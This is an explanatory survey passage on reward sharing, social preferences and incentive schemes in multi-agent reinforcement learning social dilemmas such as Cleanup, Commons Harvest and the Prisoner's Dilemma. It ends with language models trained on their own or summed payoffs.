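Dividing the rest of the reward equally among the other agents can be wasteful when an agent affects some of them more than others. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a defector gains 1 point and a cooperator produces 3 points for others. In one version, the other two players get 1.5 points each. In the other, the players form a ring, and all 3 points go to the next player.

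With equal exchange, agents can keep 60 per cent of their rewards in either version. An agent that defects keeps 0.6 of the extra point but loses its 20 per cent share of the 3 points it would have produced for others, which is also 0.6.

In the ring, however, half of what each agent gives away goes to a player whose choice does not affect that agent. If each agent instead gives 25 per cent to the one player who can help it, that player gains 0.75 by defecting and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so agents can keep 75 per cent. The advantage of giving this way increases with the size of the group. In a ring of ten players, agents can still keep 75 per cent, compared with only 25 per cent under equal exchange.

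Even when every agent affects every other, each may need to share its reward with only a few. Willis and colleagues analysed a circle of agents in which each agent's effect on another halves with every step of distance between them. In a very large circle, agents need to share only with their two nearest neighbours, and they can keep about 43 per cent of their own reward.

To find the best transfers for any payoff table, Willis and colleagues use a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. If t_ij is the share of agent i's rewards that goes to agent j, and t_ii is the share it keeps, the programme makes z as large as possible while meeting these conditions:

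- Every agent keeps at least z.
- Each agent's shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
- After the transfers, every agent gets at least as much from cooperating as from defecting, for every combination of the others' choices.

The last condition requires n × 2^(n − 1) inequalities for n players, or 5,120 for ten. On a laptop, solving the programme took 0.1 seconds for ten players and 86 seconds for 17. In a three-player game with irregular payoffs, agents could keep 49 per cent of their rewards, compared with 36 per cent under equal exchange.

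Unequal transfers can also help when it is best for only some agents to cooperate. Willis and colleagues give an example with three taxpayers and a government that wastes money if it receives too much, so the total payoff is highest when exactly two pay. Equal exchange treats all three alike, so it cannot make paying the dominant choice for two of them and evading the dominant choice for the third. At best, it makes each of the three pairs of payers an equilibrium, and the taxpayers still have to agree on who pays. Unequal transfers can make one of these outcomes dominant, but then the taxpayers who keep the least of their own reward retain only 27 per cent of it. Cleanup has a similar problem, because somebody has to eat the apples that the cleaners make possible.

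The programme does not account for fairness. Willis and colleagues tripled one player's payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so that mutual cooperation was worth 9 to that player and 3 to the other. The transfers that resolved the dilemma left each player with 6. The first player still does better than the 3 it would get from mutual defection, but it could reasonably ask for more.

### Estimating the level in Harvest and Cleanup

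A game with many steps has far too many policies to list in a payoff table. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, therefore estimate the self-interest level by training agents. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning. Commons Harvest and Cleanup had seven agents, and Externality Mushrooms had five. The agents learned independently with PPO, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds:

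1. They trained one agent alone, then added the others one at a time. Every agent kept all of its own rewards.
2. They introduced reward exchange and lowered s in nine stages. In the first stage, an agent's own apple was worth 20 times as much to it as an apple eaten by any one other agent. In the last stage, the two were worth the same. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps.
3. They chose the largest s at which the final collective return was not statistically worse than the best result at any s.

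By the end of the first step, the agents have learned to act selfishly. Willis and colleagues introduce reward exchange at this point because cooperation is hard to learn from there. If the agents still learn to cooperate, this suggests that selfish behavior is no longer stable at that value of s.

The first step also showed that the dilemma in Harvest depends on group size. An agent playing alone earned the most, and groups of two to four still did well, but the collective return collapsed with five to seven agents. An agent gets the whole benefit of each apple it eats, while all agents share the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent bears a smaller part of that loss in a larger group.

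The table gives the mean collective return near the estimated levels, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets:

| Share kept s | Weight on others k | Commons Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 0.78 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

Willis and colleagues estimate that the self-interest level is at least 0.29 but below 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and at least 0.25 but below 0.29 in Cleanup. Agents therefore had to give away about 70 to 75 per cent of their rewards, but they divided this among six others. An agent that keeps 25 per cent (s = 0.25) still values its own apple twice as much as an apple eaten by any one other agent.

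In Harvest, most of the change happened between 0.33 and 0.29, where the return nearly doubled and the differences between seeds became much smaller. At 0.29, all five groups had recovered from the collapse.

In recordings of Cleanup made before reward exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples had run out. After reward exchange was introduced, one of the three cleaned full time, eating no apples but receiving part of the others' rewards. If the other six eat 4,613 apples in equal numbers and s = 0.25, the cleaner receives about 577 and each of the others ends up with 673. If the agents gave each other's rewards the same weight but transferred nothing, their incentives would be the same, but the cleaner would earn nothing and the others 769 each.

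### A game that only looked like a dilemma

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, seems designed to be a dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to its eater, a green one gives 2 points divided among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among everyone except the eater. With five agents, a green mushroom gives its eater only 0.4 points. Yet reward exchange slightly lowered the collective return.

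Willis and colleagues found the reason by mixing policies trained in different ways and measuring how each did. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms leaves more of them for the others and gets a share of the reward when the others eat them. Agents generally earned more with policies that ate more green mushrooms, even counting only their own rewards. The total reward was highest when one agent used the less cooperative policy, so the game does not meet the definition of a social dilemma.

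Selfish agents trained with all five players from the start still ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green ones came too many steps later for PPO to detect. They learned to eat green ones when Willis and colleagues added the players gradually, probably because an eater's own share is larger in a small group. Selfish learners may therefore get a low return because they have failed to find a policy that would be better for each of them, rather than because their interests conflict.

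The same kind of test confirmed that Harvest and Cleanup are dilemmas. In Harvest, the total reward always rose when another agent used the cooperative policy, although that agent would have earned more with the selfish policy. In Cleanup, the total rose sharply when a second agent cooperated, because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution.

### What the estimates can guarantee

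In a payoff table, a self-interest threshold of 0.6 is a mathematical result, meaning that below it, cooperation is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. Training tests only the policies that a particular algorithm finds. If five groups learn to cooperate at a given self-interest level, that is evidence that selfish behavior is unstable there, but a sixth group might not learn to cooperate, and a better algorithm might find a new way to free-ride.

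The standard for full cooperation also comes from training. Willis and colleagues treat agents as fully cooperative if their collective return matches what the procedure achieves with a team reward. In Harvest, that return is still lower than what one agent earned alone, so all seven agents would do better if six stayed out of the way while the seventh harvested and shared its apples. The estimate is therefore the share agents can keep while matching the team-reward return, which may differ from the share they could keep at the best possible outcome.

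The agents' starting policies also matter. In a further test, Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, rather than agents that had already learned to act selfishly in a group. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, though more slowly. They did best at the estimated level, where they earned more than with a team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily tell which of its actions increase it.

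The agents' training history may also affect the estimate. Because the researchers lowered s in stages, agents at 0.29 had already trained for thousands of episodes at 0.33. Some of the recovery in Harvest might have happened at 0.33 with more training. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or more seeds could change the results.

The statistical test makes the boundaries even less certain. In Cleanup, agents earned 440 fewer points on average at s = 0.29 than at s = 0.25, with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, so they counted this as worse. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate for Cleanup would have been the same as for Harvest. The method accepts any s unless the test shows it to be worse. With few seeds and noisy results, it can accept a value that is worse, and so overstate how much agents can keep. A stricter test would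 require evidence that the loss is smaller than an acceptable limit chosen in advance.

### Paying instead of caring

An agent with an other-regarding reward will help others even if it gets nothing in return. A selfish agent can instead pay another agent to do something useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player promises the other 2.5 points for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 3. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 and pays 2.5, so both end up with 2.5. These payoffs equal the training rewards at k = 0.5, and cooperation is dominant. But the promise has to be binding, because once the other player has cooperated, a selfish player would rather keep the 2.5 points.

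Reward exchange solves this with one agreement made in advance, while under *gifting*, agents decide during the game when to transfer reward. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent an extra action that transfers reward to others, and tested it in a commons dilemma. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, summarise the result as better cooperation during certain phases of training. They explain that agents struggle to learn when to give because a gift lowers the giver's reward immediately, but the recipient may need many episodes to change its behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates an action by what follows in the same episode, so it counts the giver's loss but not the benefit that comes in later episodes.

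Yang and colleagues designed an agent called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) to deal with this delay. Each agent has a policy for its own actions and a separate incentive function, which decides how much reward to give each of the others, based on what they do. The agents learn in repeated rounds:

1. They play an episode, and each updates its policy using its own extrinsic reward plus the incentives it received.
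2. They play another episode with the updated policies.
3. Each agent calculates how its incentives changed the others' policies, and how those changes affected its own extrinsic return. It adjusts its incentive function to raise that return, minus a cost for the rewards it gave.

The cost affects how an agent adjusts its incentives but not how it learns its own actions. The agents' training rewards can therefore add up to more than the game's total payoff, whereas reward exchange only redistributes that payoff.

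Yang and colleagues tested LIO in Escape Room, a game in which an agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. With two agents, one could give the other 2 points to pull it and still gain 8. Independent learners without incentives never earned a positive reward, while LIO agents consistently reached the best outcome. Yang and colleagues also proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming they can calculate the effects of their incentives exactly. In Cleanup, LIO agents found a nearly optimal division of labour.

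An LIO agent needs to know how the other agents learn, or model their learning from what it observes. It also has no incentive to reward an agent whose actions do not affect the LIO agent's own return, such as the recipient in Hughes and colleagues' Dictate apples game.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong et al., 2024) combines gifts with a kind of reciprocity. Its agent, LASE, gives away part of its reward and divides the gifts according to how much each of the others has helped it. It estimates another agent's help by comparing the return it expects after that agent's action with the average over the actions the agent might have taken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a LASE agent cooperates and expects its partner to do the same half the time. It gets 3 points if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects, for an average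 of 1.5, so a partner that cooperates has raised its payoff by 1.5 and one that defects has lowered it by 1.5. The cooperator therefore receives a larger gift, whereas an agent with a fixed k values a free-rider's gains as much as a cooperator's. Kong and co-authors report that LASE promoted cooperation in games with many steps without making outcomes less fair, and that it adapted to different types of partner.

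## Agents that cannot see one another's rewards

Almost every other-regarding reward so far requires an agent to know what rewards the others have just received. A simulator can supply these rewards, but real agents rarely know them. People, for example, can't see how rewarding an experience is for somebody else. If agents cooperate only when they know each other's rewards, their success in a simulator is weak evidence that they could cooperate outside it.

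### Influence and reciprocity

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) reward an agent for changing what others do. At each step, the agent compares two sets of probabilities for another agent's actions: the probabilities given what it has just done, and their average over everything it might have done. Its bonus is the KL divergence of the first from the second. Suppose an agent is equally likely to move or stand still, and its partner goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 if the agent moves and 0.1 if the agent stands still. The average is 0.5, so the agent gets a bonus of about 0.37 either way. If the partner ignored the agent, the bonus would be zero. In one Cleanup group, an agent with this bonus learned to move only when it was going for an apple, which showed the others whether there were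 apples outside their view. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions by watching them, so it needed no access to their rewards or policies. Groups of these agents earned more in both Cleanup and Harvest than the inequity-averse groups of 2018.

Agents can also reciprocate without seeing one another's rewards. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained one selfish agent alongside imitators, which lose reward when they treat it better or worse than it treats them. An imitator learns to estimate the "niceness" of each of the selfish agent's actions, meaning how much the action raises or lowers the imitator's own expected return, and applies the same measure to its own actions. Its intrinsic reward is minus the squared difference between the two agents' recent niceness. In Cleanup with four imitators,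 the selfish agent learned to go to the river regularly to clean it, because the imitators followed and more apples then grew for everyone. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of this agent together without imitators and continued training, the copies soon stopped cleaning. A short conference version, *The Imitation Game* (2019), reports that all agents in the groups with imitators did better than selfish agents in the same games.

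Neither method rewards an agent for other agents' success. The influence bonus depends on how much the other agent's behavior changes, whether or not the change helps that agent, and Jaques and colleagues concede that influence may be uncooperative. In one of their tests, an agent with the bonus released a trapped partner in 88 per cent of episodes, while an agent without it never did. The release earned a bonus because it affected what the partner did next, not because the partner could now eat. An imitator loses nothing when it and the selfish agent harm each other equally.

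### Estimating what others earn

In a preprint from October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues keep the usual social preferences but apply them to estimated rewards instead of actual ones. Each agent trains a neural network, called a reward model, to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. The agent then applies this model to the other agents' observations and actions. If eating an apple has always given it 1 point, it estimates that another agent also gets 1 point for eating one. Mohamed and colleagues call these estimates self-referenced.

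An agent that spends all its time cleaning would soon have no recent examples of eating, and its model could forget the reward for eating an apple. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training its model on them. The social preference has no effect for the first 20,000 steps, while the model learns.

The method still assumes that each agent receives the others' observations and actions during training. A driver, by contrast, can see another car brake but doesn't receive the images from its cameras. The experiments therefore test whether agents can do without one another's rewards, but not whether they can learn about others from their own observations alone.

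Mohamed and colleagues use the estimates instead of true rewards to compute the traces that Hughes and colleagues introduced, which are running totals that count older rewards less. They then combine the traces with three preferences. A benevolent agent adds the others' mean trace to its own reward, multiplied by a weight that works much like k. The other two preferences are inequity aversion and a form of SVO.

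### Changing the reward or the update

The agents learn with PPO. Each agent has a critic, a network that predicts the agent's future return. The agent makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was worse. An estimate of the other agents' rewards can enter this process in two places.

One option is for the agent to add the social term to its extrinsic reward. The critic then learns to predict the sum, as in the earlier experiments with envy and guilt.

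The other is the weight of the policy update. The reward and the critic stay selfish, but the agent also uses its own reward model and critic to score how things went for the others. It adds these scores to its own when deciding whether to make an action more likely. Suppose an agent cleans the river and its own score is −0.2, meaning that cleaning went slightly worse for it than predicted, while the others' mean score is 0.3. If the agent gives their score a weight of 2, the total is −0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so it becomes more likely to clean.

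Benevolence generally worked well when it was applied in the update, but inequity aversion worked only when it was applied in the reward. When an inequity-averse agent is ahead, the update method gives more weight to the others' scores and less to its own, but it doesn't lower the agent's return for staying ahead. In Escape Room, where some agents must lose reward to let others out, inequity-averse agents trained with the update method never opened the door.

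### Judging an agent that cleans

Traces record only past earnings, so they make a cleaner look poor even when its work is about to produce apples. Mohamed and colleagues address this with a look-ahead term. To judge another agent, the agent adds two numbers:

estimated trace + scaled value of the other agent's position

The judging agent uses its own critic to estimate the value, which is the return it could expect if it were in the other agent's place. The scaling makes the value comparable with the trace.

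Suppose agent A has been eating and has a trace of 10, while agent B has been cleaning and has a trace of 0. If only traces are compared, A is 10 points ahead and loses reward to guilt. Suppose also that A's critic assigns a scaled value of 9 to B's position, because apples will soon grow, and 3 to A's. The totals are then 13 and 9, so A is only 4 points ahead and loses less reward. The gap narrows only if the critic assigns a higher value to B's position than to A's.

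The look-ahead partly addresses a weakness that Hughes and colleagues had acknowledged in their agents, which react to outcomes rather than predictions. Adding it doubled the collective return in Cleanup for inequity-averse agents that estimate others' rewards, but lowered the return for benevolent agents by about 300 apples. A benevolent agent is rewarded for whatever it expects the others to earn, so with the look-ahead it can be rewarded for apples that have not yet grown.

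### The experiments and Nash welfare

Mohamed and colleagues used Escape Room and Cleanup with five agents each, and Commons Harvest with seven. In Escape Room, three agents must pull the lever at the same time for the other two to leave. Agents could see the whole map in the main experiments. Training lasted 500,000 steps in Escape Room and 5 million in the other games.

They compared agents trained only on their own rewards with agents whose social preferences used either other agents' true rewards or estimates of them. They tuned the settings on three random seeds, then used those settings to train new agents on eight other seeds. This guards against reporting settings that happened to suit only the tuning seeds.

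Besides collective return and the return of the poorest agent, they report *Nash welfare*, a geometric mean of the agents' returns. In Cleanup and Commons Harvest, it is

[(1 + R_1) × (1 + R_2) × … × (1 + R_N)]^(1/N) − 1

where R_i is agent i's return per episode, averaged over the end of training, and negative returns count as zero. If five agents earn 100 each, Nash welfare is 100. If four earn 125 and the fifth earns nothing, the total is still 500, but Nash welfare falls to about 47. The equality measure used earlier falls only from 1 to 0.8. Because the formula uses averages over many episodes, agents that take turns at an unpaid job can still score highly.

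### Who eats and who cleans

In Cleanup, the groups that collected the most apples shared them very unequally. All figures are means over the eight seeds:

| Preference | Information about others' rewards | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Benevolent | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolent | Estimates, in the reward | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
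| Benevolent | Estimates, in the update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Inequity-averse | True rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity-averse | Estimates, in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |

The benevolent agents with true rewards divided into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. A benevolent agent is rewarded for apples no matter who eats them, so it has no incentive to change this arrangement. Jaques and colleagues had found the same problem when they trained agents to value the whole group's rewards. They searched over settings and found no solution to Cleanup in which the collective return was above 20 and every agent earned something.

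The inequity-averse agents using estimates and the look-ahead collected about 12 per cent fewer apples than the benevolent agents with true rewards, but shared them almost equally. Their Nash welfare was 270, almost the same as their average return of 271. They shared the cleaning slightly less equally. The two poorest agents did 51 per cent of it, whereas an equal split would have given them 40 per cent.

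Moving the estimates into the update made the division more equal, as did combining inequity aversion with the look-ahead. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the reward still left their poorest agent with nothing, just like those that used true rewards, so these results do not mean that estimates are fairer than true rewards.

The comparison between the two inequity-averse groups also can't show whether estimates have any advantage of their own over true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards hinder cooperation because an agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning. When they gave agents with true rewards a strong guilt weight, the agents stopped eating altogether, so tuning selected a weak one. But traces based on accurate estimates have the same problem, and only the group using estimates had the look-ahead to correct it. The full results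 for this version of Cleanup include no inequity-averse group with both true rewards and the look-ahead.

In Escape Room, the best possible return is 17 points, and selfish agents earned about zero. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 both with true rewards and with estimated rewards plus the look-ahead. Benevolent agents averaged 15.7 when they used estimates in the update, but earned nothing when they used estimates in the reward without the look-ahead. Agents that never leave through the door never receive the reward for leaving, so their models can't recognise that reward when others receive it.

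Even in the successful groups, the same three agents gave up reward to pull the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, and reduced an agent's reward for new gains if it had been ahead in those episodes. With the ledger, the poorest agent in the inequity-averse group gained 1.27 points per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's return fell to 13.1. The agents now shared the job but had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever at the first step about 35 per cent of the time, and exactly three did so in 18 per cent of episodes, as expected if they chose independently.

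### Re-testing the 2018 agents

The inequity-averse agents with true rewards use the same training reward as those of Hughes and colleagues, so they re-test the 2018 method. In Cleanup, they earned nearly four times as much as selfish agents (964 against 248). With both three and seven agents, the weights that worked best were 0 for envy and 0.03 for guilt, which agrees with the original finding that guilt is what helps in this game.

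In Commons Harvest, the method failed:

| Preference | Information about others' rewards | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| Benevolent | True rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Benevolent | Estimates, in the update | 416 | 8.5 | 36 |
| Inequity-averse | True rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 0.2 |
| Inequity-averse | Estimates, in the reward, with look-ahead | 271 | 0.3 | 15 |

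Only the fining beam can push a group's return below zero in this game. Mohamed and colleagues explain that envious agents who see true rewards can tell at every step that somebody is ahead, which gives them a reason to fire. These agents therefore almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The inequity-averse agents that used estimates had a lower envy weight and kept harvesting.

The mean of −1,935 does not describe a typical run. Its 95 per cent confidence interval extends 4,576 points either way, 2.365 times the size of the mean. With eight runs, that ratio results when one run accounts for the entire loss and the other seven end close to zero. That one group would have lost about 15,500 points per episode, equivalent to about 300 successful fines. The other seven earned next to nothing, which also fits the Nash welfare of 0.2. Even these groups did much worse than selfish agents,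 because they hardly ate.

Envy and the use of true rewards also can't explain every collapse, because benevolent agents that used estimates in the reward still averaged −1,604. Their mean and confidence interval are consistent with seven runs of around 390 points and one of around −15,600.

The re-test differs from the original experiment in ways that matter for envy. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five with A3C, and their agents could observe everyone's trace. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of seven with PPO on a different map, with newly tuned weights. Their agents could see the whole map but not the traces, and the other agents all appeared in the same colour. An envious agent could therefore lose reward because another agent was ahead, but it could not tell which one. This makes it harder to fine the agents that overeat, and those fines were how envy preserved the orchard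 in 2018.

The re-test is therefore good evidence that the Cleanup result holds with another learning algorithm. It also shows that the Harvest result does not hold in every version of the game, but not that the original result was wrong. Showing that would require repeating the experiment with the original algorithm, group size and weights, and with agents that can see the traces. The original result also included heavy losses to fines.

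In a successful Commons Harvest group that used true rewards, one benevolent agent ate about 560 of the group's 657 apples. Agents that used estimates in the update shared more equally and on average ate their apples four times as late in the episode as selfish agents did. However, the highest Nash welfare in the game, 42, came from a control in which agents ignored the others and only the scale of their own rewards changed, so a high Nash welfare in this game is not evidence that agents care about one another.

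### When agents see only part of the map

The look-ahead depends on whether an agent's critic can evaluate another agent's position, which is easier when every observation contains the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues repeated the experiments in Cleanup and Commons Harvest with a view of 15 by 15 cells, the size Hughes and colleagues used, and retuned all the agents.

In Cleanup, the previously cooperative inequity-averse agents earned nothing once they had to estimate one another's rewards, even though their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. Removing the look-ahead raised their return to 111, and adding it to agents with true rewards lowered theirs from 573 to zero. The critic had to value parts of the map from a position where it had not learned to judge them, so agents reacted to inequality that did not exist. Giving the agents a memory recovered only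 part of the loss, bringing the return to about 400 apples.

Benevolent agents that used estimates in the update were much less affected. They collected about 1,280 apples in Cleanup, as they had with the full view, and 1,725 when they had a memory. In Commons Harvest, they collected 646, compared with 187 for selfish agents. An error in the update adds noise to the credit an agent gives its actions, but it does not create a false penalty in the agent's reward.

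This method has a different weakness: it averages the scores of all the other agents, so the effect of one agent's action on any one of them counts for less as the group grows. In Escape Room, the method achieved 69 per cent of the best possible return with ten agents and none with twelve.

### When agents value different things

An agent can use a model of its own reward to correctly infer another agent's reward only if both get the same reward for the same events. Otherwise, the model estimates what the first agent would have received in the other's place. For example, an agent that gets no reward for eating apples would estimate that another agent gets none either, even if it does.

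Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder difference in the unequal version of Cleanup mentioned earlier, where apples are worth double to two of the five agents. They kept the settings they had tuned for equal rewards. The agents using estimated rewards still divided the returns more evenly than those using true rewards. With inequity aversion, the poorest agent earned 224 using estimates and 117 using true rewards. With benevolence, it earned 101 using estimates and 1 using true rewards.

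If all five agents eat 100 apples, an agent that gets 1 point per apple estimates that everyone has earned 100 points, and one that gets 2 points per apple estimates that everyone has earned 200. Both estimates make the outcome look equal, although two agents have earned twice as much as the other three. Consistent with this, the inequity-averse agents that used estimates ate nearly equal numbers of apples and shared the cleaning.

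The agents with true rewards could have taken the difference into account but didn't either, so the test can't show how much harm comes from judging others by one's own rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest comparing the estimates with a preference that responds to the difference when it is visible, such as inequity aversion with true rewards and a strong guilt weight.

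## Language models trained on both players' payoffs

Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, which started with random policies, a language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, some of it about fairness, promises and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Developers often train such models further by reinforcement learning, and the reward can include another party's payoff, as in a grid game. In the experiments so far, models trained on both players' payoffs cooperated almost perfectly with each other but lost heavily to models trained only on their own payoffs.

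### Playing a matrix game in text

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR conference, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used PPO to train a small open language model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They wrote the values they wanted to teach as explicit reward functions, one utilitarian and one deontological (based on duties). Developers usually teach a model values by collecting people's preferences between its answers, which leaves the values implicit.

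A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a game with two actions, the probabilities of the two action tokens are the model's policy. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained the same Gemma model in this way:

1. A prompt gives the model the number of players, the available actions, the payoffs and both players' last moves.
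2. The model answers with a single token, such as C or D. Any other answer brings a penalty, and the round does not enter the game's history.
3. After 20 rounds, PPO makes the choices that led to higher returns more likely, and the next game begins.

### Rewards for payoffs and rewards for acts

The moral rewards come from an earlier study of much simpler learners, which store an estimated value for each action in a table. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had pairs of these learners play 10,000 rounds of three games, seeing only the two moves of the previous round. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs were 4 for exploiting the partner, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited. An agent's training reward then depends on its type:

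| Type of agent | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Deontological, if the partner cooperated last round | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian agent receives the sum of both payoffs, which gives it the same incentives as k = 0.5. With these payoffs, any k above one third makes cooperation dominant. The deontological agent loses 5 points if it defects in the round after its partner cooperated, and otherwise receives nothing. The kindness agent receives 5 points whenever it cooperates.

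Only the utilitarian and equality rewards are other-regarding, because only they use the partner's payoff. Suppose the rules changed so that a player who cooperates with a defector gets 9 points instead of 1. Defecting on a cooperator would then give the utilitarian agent 4 + 9 = 13 points, more than the 6 it gets for mutual cooperation, so it would start to defect. The deontological agent would still lose 5 points for defecting on a cooperator, even though its partner now gains from it.

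Basing an agent's reward on its partner's payoff does not necessarily reward it for helping the partner. The equality agent gets the highest possible reward for mutual defection, since both players then earn the same. The deontological penalty does not guarantee cooperation either. Two deontological agents that always defect are not penalized after the first round, because neither is defecting on a partner that has just cooperated. Their reward from then on is zero, the same as if they always cooperated.

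The two moral rewards used for the language model also differ when the opponent keeps defecting. The utilitarian agent gets 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating even though this lowers its own game payoff. The deontological agent gets zero either way, so its reward gives it no reason to keep cooperating or to retaliate.

### Retraining and transfer to other games

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* reports that further training on moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. A developer may therefore not have to start over with a new model after selfish training. But later training on the model's own payoff could presumably undo the moral training, since mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

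Some of the moral strategies learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma carried over to several other matrix games. How much this shows about what the models learned depends on the games. In all three games of the 2023 study (the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a version of Chicken), cooperating raises the total payoff whatever the partner does. In these games, a model that had only learned to always cooperate would behave exactly like one that had learned to maximise the total.

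The two habits are easier to tell apart in a game where they lead to different choices, such as the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and −1. Cooperating with a defector lowers the total in that game, so a model that tries to maximize the total should defect against a defector, while a model that always cooperates would not.

*MoralReason* (2025), which trains models on moral reasoning more generally, makes the related criticism that the training and test games in this work are so similar, and the training so long, that the results can hardly prove generalisation. It also objects that the training is based only on the model's final choice, not the reasoning behind it. Two models that cooperate might do so for different reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

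### Training on one's own payoff

Language models often start out fairly cooperative but stop cooperating when trained on their own payoff. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of Gemma models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each on its own payoff. In all five runs, both models ended up defecting and earned 1 point per round, although mutual cooperation would have earned them 3. In the Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs settled on hunting hares.

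Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained the models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each game's return with the average of other games played under the same conditions and makes the moves from better-than-average games more likely. They removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" from the prompt and called the actions A and B to keep the models from relying on text about the game in their earlier training data. Every model's payoff started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell towards it.

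They also tested two games about dividing items. In both, the models learned to claim as much as possible, even when the items were worth more to the other player. Some Qwen models did better for a while before they too began claiming as much as possible.

### What summed payoffs change

Trust-and-Split, the more complex of the two division games, has two players divide coins over several rounds. At the start of each round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players send each other one message each in ordinary language, and then both claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more coins than there are, each player gets a share in proportion to its claim. Both players see each other's hands and claims before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied.

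The reported payoffs match a game with ten coins per round. If the player with the winning hand takes all the coins, it gets 100 points and the other gets none, so each averages 50 as the hands change. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. By claiming the coins, the player with the losing hand gains only 5 points and its partner loses 50. An agent with k above 5/55, or about 0.09, gets more reward by leaving the coins to its partner.

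Piche and colleagues trained one group of models on the sum of both payoffs, the same reward as the utilitarian agent's, and another on each model's own payoff. They also trained a third group with Advantage Alignment, a method explained below. The table gives the points per round that the model in each row earned against each partner. All of them are Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, and the figures are averages over eight training runs:

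| Model trained on | Partner: own payoff | Partner: summed payoffs | Partner: Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed payoffs | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Models trained on the sum of both players' payoffs earned almost the maximum when paired with each other, nearly twice as much as pairs of selfish models. Against selfish models, they earned 17.5 points while the selfish models earned 50.6. Prosocial players are exploited in the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this game the players can talk.

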